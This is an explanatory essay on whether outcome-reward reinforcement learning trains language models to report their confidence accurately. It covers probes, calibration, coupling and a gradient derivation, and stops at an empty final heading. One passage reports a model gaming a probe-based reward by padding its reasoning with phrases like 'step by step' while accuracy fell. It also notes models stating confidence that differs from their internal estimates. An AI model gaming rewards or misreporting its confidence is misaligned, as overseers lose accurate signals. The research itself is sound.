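# Whether reinforcement learning trains language models to report their internal estimates

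## The argument that outcome rewards leave reports untrained

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an update to the network makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Through this training, the model's internal activity can come to carry information about its own situation, such as how likely its current attempt is to succeed. Users would like to have that information because it can help them decide what to do next. For example, a programmer who reads "about 40% sure this fixes the bug" knows to run the tests again.

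According to one argument, the training gives the model no incentive to report its chances of being right accurately. The score depends on whether the answer is right, so an accurate report does not raise it and an inflated one does not lower it. Researchers disagree about how much follows from this, and the disagreement depends on details of how the training works.

### How outcome rewards train a model

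Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning then treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. A computer draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. Each complete response is called a *rollout*. Two rollouts of the same prompt usually differ because the draws are random.

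An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on whether the final answer or task result is right, typically 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with one reward for correct final answers and another for following the required layout, but did not constrain the reasoning before the answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not depend directly on checking.

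The update that does this work is the *policy gradient*. It makes the sampled tokens more likely when their rollout did better than expected and less likely when it did worse. The size of "better than expected" is the *advantage*, which multiplies the update to the rollout's tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gets its expectation by sampling a group of G rollouts of the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average:

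$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

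In standard GRPO every token of a rollout shares the same advantage, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out. That includes the tokens of any remark about confidence. A successful rollout that ends with "I'm only 20% sure" gets that remark reinforced along with the algebra. (For a remark written after the answer, these pushes cancel on average, which takes a short proof.)

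An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished response. This prediction is an explicit estimate of success, but it is separate from the policy and never appears in the text. GRPO doesn't use a value model. The DeepSeek-AI Team's supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper cites the computing resources a value model needs and the difficulty of predicting the final reward from a partial response, since a long response may later revise or contradict its opening. GRPO therefore doesn't directly train any network to predict success. If the policy contains such a prediction, it either came from pretraining or developed because it helped produce right answers.

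### An estimate, a token probability and a stated confidence

Suppose a model is counting the ways to tile a board in a competition problem. After two thousand tokens of case analysis, it has missed a case and reached a total of 204. It writes "The answer is 204" and gives a confidence of 90%, because the prompt asks for one. This example involves at least three different numbers.

One is an *internal estimate*, a quantity in the model's activations that tracks something about the model's situation, in this case the chance that the attempt will fail. Researchers can't read this estimate in the model's output, so they look for it with a *probe*, a small predictor trained on the activations to test what information they contain. Suppose the probe predicts a 65% chance of failure.

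Another is the probability that the policy gives to the token "204" when it writes the answer. That will be close to 100% because the model is copying the number from the line above, which ends in "total = 204". Fan and colleagues point out more generally that generation probabilities reflect how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be correct.

The last number, the 90%, is a *report*, which is a statement in the model's output, in words or numerals, about an internal estimate. A report that gives a probability of being right is a *stated confidence*.

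Outcome rewards can drive the token probability away from the chance of being right. *SanSi* (2026) explains why for a model that chooses among listed options. If the first of two candidate answers is right 60% of the time on similar problems, and the second is right the other 40%, a policy that picks the first with probability *p* gets an average reward of 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is largest when *p* is 1. So the best policy under this reward gives the first answer a probability of 1, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time.

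In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a real case in which a model's stated confidence differed from its internal estimate. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York instead of Glasgow and stated a confidence of 85, while the probe's reading of its activations was about 66. Both figures are too high for a wrong answer, and showing which source is better would require scoring both on many questions.

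### Accuracy and coupling

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is the best possible score. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

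*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A model that says 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, with an ECE of 0.45 if half its answers are wrong.

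Xi and colleagues found something close to that second pattern. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions of which Qwen3-14B got about 27% right, the model's stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.812 but a poor ECE of 0.529. Their probe, trained on a different question set, had an AUROC of 0.913 and an ECE of 0.014. So the activations held well-calibrated information that the stated confidence didn't reflect. The model may not use that information, though, since a probe can find a pattern in the activations that plays no part in what the model does next. Calling the information an "estimate" therefore claims slightly more than a probe alone can show.

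Unlike either of these measures, *coupling* concerns where a report comes from. A report is coupled to an internal estimate if changing the estimate causes the report to change. The idea follows *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which calls a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the two. In the tiling example, a researcher could test for coupling by altering the activations to lower the estimated chance of success from 35% to 10%, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the stated confidence falls.

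A report can pass every test of accuracy and fail this one. Suppose the tiling problem is the last on its exam, and the model states 35% because models of its kind solve about a third of last problems. Over many exams that number would be well calibrated. Push the internal estimate down and the report stays at 35%, since it came from the visible difficulty of the question. Anyone who knew the exam could have supplied it. (The converse happens too. A model that states 85% when its estimate is 35% and 70% when its estimate is 10% has a coupled report on a useless scale.)

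Such outside cues predicted success quite well in the experiments of *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026). Hathidara trained a model to state, at each step of a long task, its confidence that the whole episode would succeed. In simulated household chores, text adventure games and online shopping, the trained model's stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850, respectively. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. Episodes that run long have usually gone wrong, and an observer can notice this without looking inside the model. When Hathidara removed the part of the stated confidence that step and length explain, AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 remained, so the reports did contain some further information. But he separates three reasons why stated confidence might rank successes above failures: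 the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the episode is near its end. Only the second concerns the particular attempt, and even that may be visible in the transcript.

Changing the problem also won't show whether the stated confidence depends on the internal estimate. If a researcher swaps in a harder board, both may fall even if each responds separately to the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with the term "causal bypassing" for the general problem, in which an intervention produces an accurate self-report without going through the internal state.

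This is hard in practice because the internal information is largely about the question. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC was only 0.650 on Qwen3-14B. The probe mostly distinguished questions the model knows from questions it doesn't. A report inferred from the question would therefore agree with the probe much of the time, whether or not it was coupled to the internal estimate. For similar reasons, Song, Lederman and colleagues require more than coupling in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. Coupling is the more useful standard for studying what training does to reports, because a training signal can create or destroy a causal link whether or not an outsider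 could have guessed the same number.

### The argument in premises

With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reward depends only on the outcome.
2. Good action on hard tasks needs self-estimates, so training on outcomes tends to build or sharpen them.
3. The report of an estimate does not affect the outcome.
4. Therefore nothing in the training rewards an accurate report over an inaccurate one.

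In the tiling example, the grading program compares "204" with the reference answer and returns 0. It would return 0 whether the model stated 90% or 5% confidence. Fan and colleagues describe the correctness reward as "indifferent to the model's confidence", and Xi and colleagues say much the same.

Premise 1 describes a choice by the developer. Developers can instead reward the report directly, using a *proper scoring rule* (a formula whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one), or train the report to match what a probe finds. The argument doesn't apply to models trained in either of these ways.

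Premise 2 is an empirical claim. The conclusion would hold without it, but there might be nothing inside the model worth reporting. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's tendency to recheck its work is suggestive but indirect evidence of an estimate in the activations, since it is hard to recheck at the right moments without something that tracks when things have gone wrong.

Premise 3 is true of a number that follows the answer and is seen only by the grader. It is much less certain when the model writes "I doubt this count" partway through its response, because later tokens depend on earlier ones and stating doubt can lead the model to recheck the count.

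The argument doesn't imply that reports will be inaccurate or uncoupled from the estimates, though readers easily infer this. An unrewarded report can be accurate for other reasons. The same parameters produce the estimate and the report, so an update that makes one more accurate may do the same for the other. Pretraining may also have already linked the two in a way that reinforcement learning preserves. Both possibilities are consistent with the whole argument.

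### What each stage of training rewards

The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the fullest case that ordinary training gives models no incentive to introspect, going through the stages of training in turn. It accepts that developers could train introspection deliberately.

In pretraining, the model predicts text written by other people and sometimes by other models. The author argues that looking at its own activations would help little, because a different process produced the text. A good model of humans is more useful for this task than a good model of itself. A network might get good at imitating people by working as they do, and learn to inspect the resemblance, but the essay treats this as speculation. Pretraining also gives the model no reason to take the word "I" as referring to itself. Its own states are irrelevant when it predicts how a stranger's Reddit comment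 about mental imagery will continue, and a chat transcript looks a lot like a Reddit thread. So even a model that could introspect might not put the results into the assistant's lines. Pretraining text contains a great deal of human self-description, but learning to imitate it is a different skill from checking whether it is accurate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. It favours responses that people prefer, so it rewards a model for learning what users like. The author grants that tracking uncertainty could help a model avoid falsehoods, but denies that this requires anything as robust as introspection.

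The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. The case for self-estimates is strongest here, because a model might gain from knowing that its current approach is failing. The essay replies that "A model can judge a line of text is misguided or fruitless without introspection." A model can judge a user's sentence this way, so it can presumably judge its own. Anyone who says that outcome training rewards introspection has to explain what the model gains beyond rereading its work and using the context in the ordinary way. The author also doubts that this stage can create a capacity the base model lacks altogether, since it works by favouring the better of the attempts the model already makes.

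The point about rereading weakens the inference from rechecking to internal estimates, but it proves less about confidence reports than it may seem to. The transcript of the tiling problem shows which case analysis the model chose, but not that a different analysis had nearly the same probability at the time. Attention carries information forward from earlier positions in the text, so later tokens can draw on the activations from that moment. A policy that learned to start over after such close calls would be using information that no reader of the transcript has. This might still not count as introspection under the essay's definition, which requires the model to represent its own states *as* its own states, but coupling doesn't require that.

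Introspection might help a model learn patterns across many problems, and the argument for rejecting this possibility is weaker. It is that the model trains on each problem separately and has no persistent memory. But training on every problem updates the same weights, so a general habit of noticing trouble could accumulate there.

The essay's remaining claim is that introspective skills needn't generalise. An animal under pressure only to tell day from night would evolve some sensitivity to light, but there would be no reason to expect colour vision as well. The author supposes that a model trained to count the positions at which someone had duplicated its internal state would probably become excellent at that and no better at any other kind of self-report. Each attention head extracts particular information for a particular use. The claim seems right, at least as a default. If a model's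 stated confidence follows its internal estimate, that is no evidence that it reports its goals or reasons accurately. Similarly, the best model in a 2024 test gave the correct number of tokens in a string only 12% of the time, but this tells us little about how well models report their confidence.

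## How outcome rewards shape estimates that guide action

The argument's second premise is that acting well on hard tasks requires self-estimates, so training on outcomes tends to build or sharpen them. Researchers have good evidence that policies contain information about their chances of success, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produced this information or that policies act on it.

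### Why an estimate would raise the reward

Suppose the model is halfway through its token budget on the tiling problem, with a messy case analysis unfinished. It has room to finish the analysis or start over with a different method, but not both. Starting over gives the right answer half the time. Half of the analyses that reach this stage are sound, and finishing one of those gives the right answer 80% of the time. The rest contain a mistake, and finishing one of those gives the right answer 20% of the time.

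A policy that always finishes or always starts over is right 50% of the time. A policy that can tell sound analyses from flawed ones will finish the sound ones and start over on the rest, which makes it right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. The outcome reward favours this policy, although it doesn't refer to an estimate. Similar reasoning applies to decisions about whether to check a step or stop.

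The policy in this example only needs to distinguish chances of success above 50% from those below it. A signal that read 0.9 for sound analyses and 0.6 for flawed ones would work as well as a calibrated one, as long as the policy switched methods at a threshold between those values. So the reward encourages discrimination but does little to encourage calibration. A superficial cue, such as the length of the analysis, would also work if it separated sound analyses from flawed ones.

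There is a more formal version of the idea. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an idealised kind of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness along with success. The best policy π* then satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

where *s* is the text so far, *a* is a possible next token, *Q\** is the value of choosing that token, *V\** is the value of the current position, and τ sets the amount of randomness. They take this as a motivation for looking for value information inside a capable policy, and are clear that it isn't a proof. The formula arguably supports something narrower. The policy depends only on the difference between *Q\** and *V\**, so if every option becomes worse by the same amount, the policy doesn't change. A model whose attempt will fail whatever it writes next gains nothing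 from knowing so. An estimate of success is worth having when some option doesn't depend on the current attempt, such as starting over or passing the question to someone else.

None of this concerns PPO's value model, also called the critic. The critic only supplies a baseline for the training update, and the policy has no access to it while generating text, so a good critic is no evidence that the policy itself can estimate how well it is doing.

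### What probes find in the policy

Xu and colleagues looked for such information with a probe they trained by *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, in which a predictor learns to agree with its own later predictions. At each token, the probe takes one layer's activations and outputs a number. Training pushes that number toward the one at the next token, and the last number toward the final reward of 0 or 1. The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe's accuracy barely changed even when fewer than 1% of the layer's coordinates remained. The researchers call these remaining coordinates *value neurons*.

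Before the model has written anything, this probe is only moderately good. Its AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. The models' stated confidence, requested before any attempt, averaged 0.52. But question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it had a higher AUROC than the probe on both benchmarks. The 0.67 slightly overstates the probe's performance because the researchers used the best-performing number of neurons in each case. By the end of a response, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on a different mathematics benchmark.

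The researchers trained a second probe to detect sudden changes in the chance of success. They split responses into paragraphs, sampled new continuations from each break to measure how often they succeeded, and trained the probe to predict how much each paragraph had helped or hurt. They call the coordinates it relied on *dopamine neurons*, after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In the examples they plotted, the activity of one such neuron dipped where the reasoning went wrong. The general relationship was much weaker, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.28 across layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, even after they excluded paragraphs that changed the chance of success by less than 0.3. Still, when they used the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for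 choosing at random.

A much simpler method also works. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's activations at the start of its reasoning from those at the end. They averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions, then classified each new solution by which average its own difference was closer to. This was right for 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o when it judged the text that followed the reasoning. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the two were almost equal, at 81.1% and 80.1%. The method could also rank 64 solutions to the same problem. A majority vote among all 64 solved 56.7% of the problems, and a vote among the 16 best-ranked solved 70.0%. Knowing that a problem is hard doesn't help to rank solutions to it, so the activations must contain information about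 the particular attempt.

In the tiling example, the model had to compare its current attempt with a fresh one. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of a fresh attempt succeeding can also be estimated from the model's activations. Its method, POISE, uses a linear probe that takes activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. The probe learns to predict the reward of a *different* rollout of the same prompt, so it estimates how often the model solves that problem rather than whether the current response is correct.

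On a set of mathematics problems, the probe's predictions for Qwen3-4B had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's measured success rate over eight attempts, compared with 0.68 for a separately trained critic as large as the policy. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including some with the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the critic saw only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a completed response. Activations from the prompt alone predicted success much less well. The probe presumably relies partly on how the attempt went, which is good evidence of how hard the problem is.

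Choi and colleagues then used these predictions as the baseline in training, in place of GRPO's group average. This requires two rollouts per prompt, compared with eight in their GRPO-style comparison, so each batch can include more prompts. The baseline for each rollout comes from the other rollout's activations, because if it came from the rollout's own, a response that looked successful would get a high baseline and earn little credit for being right. Using the rollout's own activations lowered the average score on seven mathematics competitions from 50.1% to 40.7%. In the main experiments, POISE slightly outperformed DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, by 58.1 to 56.8 on average for Qwen3-4B and by 49.9 to 48.0 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The estimate is therefore good enough to train with, but here the training algorithm uses it, and the policy itself might not.

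### Before and after reinforcement learning

Much of this information seems to predate reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, a pretrained model, and on two models that other developers had made from it using different reinforcement learning methods. They compared the top 1% of neurons in each. The overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) between the base model and its two descendants was 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. This means the base model shared about 44% of its value neurons with each descendant. The two descendants overlapped slightly less with each other (0.24) than with the base model, which would be unexpected if reinforcement learning had created the neurons. The comparison locates the information but doesn't show whether training made it more accurate.

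Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) made that comparison directly in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that another developer had already trained on worked solutions. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on outcomes, its success rate rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. The AUROC of a linear probe at the end of the reasoning rose from 0.912 to 0.982, and the probe's average AUROC for ranking different attempts at the same puzzle rose from 0.882 to 0.927. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.974 after the same kind of training.

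The signal was clearer after outcome training, although it was already strong before. The improvement is harder to interpret because the probe that Yeung and Ramaswamy trained on the earlier model, applied unchanged to the later one, had an AUROC of 0.953, which was higher than its score on the earlier model. Reinforcement learning may have made the original signal clearer, or it may have changed the model's mistakes so that the remaining ones were easier to detect. A Countdown equation is also easy to check once it is written, so a probe at the end of the reasoning could be detecting the result of checking the text.

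Choi and colleagues tested their probe every 40 steps throughout training against success rates over eight new rollouts. Its accuracy stayed about the same while the policy improved. Because they kept refitting the probe, this result shows that the information remained available but gives no sign that training added to it. The three studies suggest that reinforcement learning preserves estimates of success and sometimes sharpens them, but offer little evidence that it creates them.

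### Whether the policy uses the information

Researchers can test whether the policy uses what a probe finds by damaging the relevant activations. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 75.2% on the mathematics benchmark. The score fell to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it between 73.4% and 77.0%. Zeroing value neurons in the earliest of these layers barely changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

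These effects are large, but they don't show that the model had been using an estimate of success. Losing this estimate should lead to worse decisions about when to recheck or start over, but it is hard to see why it would make the model fail at nearly everything, as it did when the damage was in the fifth layer. The selected neurons may carry other information that long reasoning depends on, and small errors have more time to accumulate in long responses than in short factual answers. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and point out that the selected neurons might overlap with coordinates that have large activations, and that a probe trained on different rollouts might select different neurons.

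Yeung and Ramaswamy tried a gentler intervention called *steering*, in which a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations and lets the model continue. They added the probe's "correct" direction at the end of the reasoning. At three strengths, the model's accuracy differed from its accuracy under a random direction by −7, +2 and −3 percentage points. With 97 test cases, these differences are indistinguishable from noise. They conclude that the direction predicts correctness without controlling it. That seems right, but accuracy is an odd thing to measure here, because raising a model's estimate of success should make it less likely to check its work, rather than make its arithmetic correct. By the end of the reasoning, there is also little checking left to influence.

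A more telling result from the same project is that the small model had the information it needed to earn a higher reward but hadn't learned to use it. The model often wrote several answers in a row, and the grader counted only the last. In 490 rollouts, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. A probe applied at the start of each answer in these rollouts estimated the probability that the answer was right, averaging 0.86 for the first and 0.15 for the last. The model's activations therefore already indicated that its final answer was probably wrong when it began writing it. When the researchers used the probe to choose which answer to submit, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 66.1%, close to the 67.1% achievable with perfect selection. This behavior may be specific to a very small model after a short training run, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version almost never wrote more than one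 answer.

The project also shows how far a probe's direction can be from the thing it predicts. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the grader with the probe, so that the model earned reward for activations that *looked* correct. Starting from the model that had already been through outcome training, the probe's average score climbed from 0.45 to 0.99 while real accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Starting from the earlier model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. In that second run the policy had learned to fill its reasoning with phrases like "step by step", which had accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. Performance didn't collapse when they multiplied the probe's score by the grader's, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. (Using a probe to train the model's *reports* is a different proposal, with its own section below.)

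### Abstaining and delegating

Better evidence that models use their confidence comes from giving them a choice that should depend on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured the probability each model gave its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the other factors they considered, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find the answer.

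To test for causation, they steered one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which the model had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, all answered correctly. The difference in average activations between the two sets served as a "high confidence" direction. Adding it made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. In a statistical analysis, most of the effect came from a shift of confidence between abstaining and the real options, and a smaller part came from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

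This is the most direct causal evidence available for the premise, but the way the researchers built the direction weakens it. They sorted the questions by how close the model came to abstaining, so the direction could partly encode a tendency to choose the fifth option. Adding it would then change the abstention rate without acting through any estimate of being right. A direction built from the first round, when abstaining wasn't an option, would avoid this problem, but the researchers chose the second round on the grounds that steering works best with activations from the same setting. In another phase, they told the models what level of confidence to require before answering, and the models used their confidence to follow the instruction, which is harder to explain as a fixed tendency to abstain. They also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention, which bears on whether reports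 and actions draw on the same signal, a question discussed in a later section.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used behavior rather than self-reports to test whether models can sense their own uncertainty. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of practice questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

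A model could do well without any such sense by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length and similar features, and for some models he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between getting a question wrong in an earlier test and delegating it was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, which means that earlier errors explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in the models' choices. Delegation correlated more strongly with the spread of the model's answer probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that the models use an internal signal that is only a fair guide to correctness. Newer models generally did better. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had got every practice question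 right, and Ackerman suspects that later stages of training caused this. He acknowledges that he can't rule out that the models relied on general knowledge, acquired in training, about which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

Neither experiment compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so neither shows that outcome rewards produced the behaviour. Outcome rewards are an unlikely source of abstention. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing never earns less than abstaining, so training on that reward alone gives a model no incentive to abstain. The tendency to abstain must have come from elsewhere, or the models must be applying an estimate that they developed for another purpose.

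### When reward fails to teach the state

The evidence so far comes from pretrained models. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) asked what an untrained network can learn from reward. The tasks are *finite automata*, simple machines that move between a few states as they receive symbols. In the parity task, for instance, the machine's state depends on whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. The agent can't know its chance of success without tracking the state, so if it fails to learn the state, it also fails to learn an estimate of that chance.

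Allchin trained small recurrent networks, with about 63,000 parameters each, on 153 randomly generated automata. He tested each network with a probe for the true state and compared its reward with the best achievable. Of the automata, 103 were *permutation automata*, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same place. These are hard because different states never merge, so the agent has to keep track of everything so far. The trained networks failed the state probe on 86 of these 103 automata and on 20 of the other 50. Networks of the same design could learn the states when Allchin trained them on the right answers, so they weren't too small.

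This looks like strong evidence against the premise, until one considers how much reward the failing networks earned. Allchin's counts give the following breakdown:

| | At least 85% of the best reward | Less than 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the state probe | 26 | 21 |
| Failed the state probe | 2 | 104 |

The agents did well on 28 automata, and on 26 of those their networks encoded the state. In most of the failures, the agent learned neither the state nor how to act. These cases do not contradict the premise, which is only that good action needs an estimate.

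The results count against the idea that training will teach an agent whatever it needs to act well. In the parity task, if even one later symbol is random, the final count is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the agent did earlier. An agent that doesn't yet track the count can't correct for this, so it learns almost nothing from the reward about its early choices. Allchin derives an upper limit on this learning signal for agents whose later choices don't depend on what happened after the early ones. For parity, when the agent controls half the symbols, the limit halves with each remaining step and falls to about a thousandth after ten. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that reacts to later symbols, but such an agent would first have to learn to track the count.

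The 21 automata in the upper right of the table are another reason for caution, because those networks encoded the state but still acted poorly. On one task of this kind, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent's next choice changed accordingly. In two of five training runs, the edit had no more effect than a random change of the same size.

Unlike these small networks, which had only the reward to learn from, a language model starts reinforcement learning with estimates of success already in its activations. It can also write a running count into its reasoning and read it back, so it doesn't have to hold the whole state internally. Allchin ran a small trial with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, without written reasoning. On tasks short enough to learn, a probe could partly recover the state before and throughout reinforcement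 learning. No model earned a high reward without the state.

The rates from the small networks therefore don't carry over to language models, and 86 out of 103 is not an estimate of how often language models lack self-knowledge. The problem with the learning signal could still apply to them. An agent that works for hours and receives a single reward at the end would benefit greatly from knowing early that its approach was failing. But if later chance events largely decide the outcome, the agent will learn little from the reward about recognizing a failing approach, and any estimate it has will come mostly from pretraining.

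## The gradient on a report written after the answer

A GRPO update treats a report like the rest of its rollout, so after a wrong answer it makes the report less likely, whether the model wrote "90% sure" or something cautious. On average these effects cancel, so outcome rewards don't teach the model to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Why the pushes cancel

Write *h* for all the text up to and including the final answer, and *c* for the report that follows. The model writes *c* with probability π_θ(*c* | *h*), where θ stands for all the network's parameters. The grader looks only at the answer, so once *h* is fixed, the advantage *A* is fixed too. The report adds *A* ∇ log π_θ(*c* | *h*) to the update, where the gradient ∇ log π_θ(*c* | *h*) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of *c*. Averaging over every report the model might write after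 *h* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[A\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid h)\right] = A\sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid h) = A\sum_c \nabla \pi_\theta(c \mid h) = A\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step takes *A* outside the average because *A* is the same for every report. The second step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible reports add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

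The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes its probabilities. It covers every parameter, including those that also affect the answer, and it holds whether *c* is a single number or a whole paragraph.

The identity is standard. Fan and colleagues credit this kind of gradient estimate to Williams (1992), and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, uses the identity to prove that an update shouldn't reinforce actions for rewards that came before them. The same reasoning applies to the report because the answer has already determined the score, even though a grader usually assigns it after the report.

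It doesn't apply to a remark that can change the answer. OpenAI gives the example of someone who chooses each morning, with equal probability, between a jog and going to work early. Given only what happened before the choice, the chance of a jog is 50%. Given that the person went to work early, it is zero. In the same way, if "I doubt this count" leads the model to recheck its work, the remark will be more common among successful rollouts than the policy's own probabilities imply. *A* then depends on the remark and can't come outside the average. (A later section covers these earlier remarks.)

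GRPO's advantage also depends on the other rollouts in the group, but only through their rewards, which their answers determine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. The extra weight makes the pushes on some reports larger but leaves them balanced.

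PPO is less safe because it can calculate a token's advantage partly from the change in the value model's prediction when that token appears. If confident reports have more often followed right answers, the prediction may rise when the model writes "90%", which gives the report a positive advantage. Training with an imperfect value model could therefore reinforce confident reports even though they don't increase the reward.

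### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. After a right answer, it states "90%" with probability 0.7 and "50%" with probability 0.3. After a wrong answer, it states either figure with probability 0.5.

In a large group, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a wrong answer has an advantage of about −1.22. Let the parameter be the log-odds of stating "90%". When this has probability *p*, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for "90%" and −*p* for "50%". After a wrong answer *p* is 0.5, so the expected update is

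$$-1.22 \times \left[\,0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.5)\,\right] = 0$$

The update discourages whichever number the model states, "90%" or "50%", equally strongly. After a right answer, *p* is 0.7, and the bracket becomes 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is also zero. "50%" gets a larger push each time it appears, but it appears less often.

The model's average stated confidence rises anyway. It is 0.78 after right answers and 0.70 after wrong ones, so at an accuracy of *a* the overall average is 0.70 + 0.08*a*. This starts at 0.748 and approaches 0.78 as training makes right answers more common:

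| Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.748 | 0.148 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.764 | 0.104 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.776 | 0.174 | 0.60 |

Discrimination stays the same, because it depends only on the confidence the model states after right and wrong answers. Calibration improves until accuracy matches stated confidence, then gets worse as accuracy rises above it. The model's reporting rule never changes, but a researcher who saw only the first two rows might conclude that outcome rewards had taught the model to report its confidence more accurately.

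### The covariance formula

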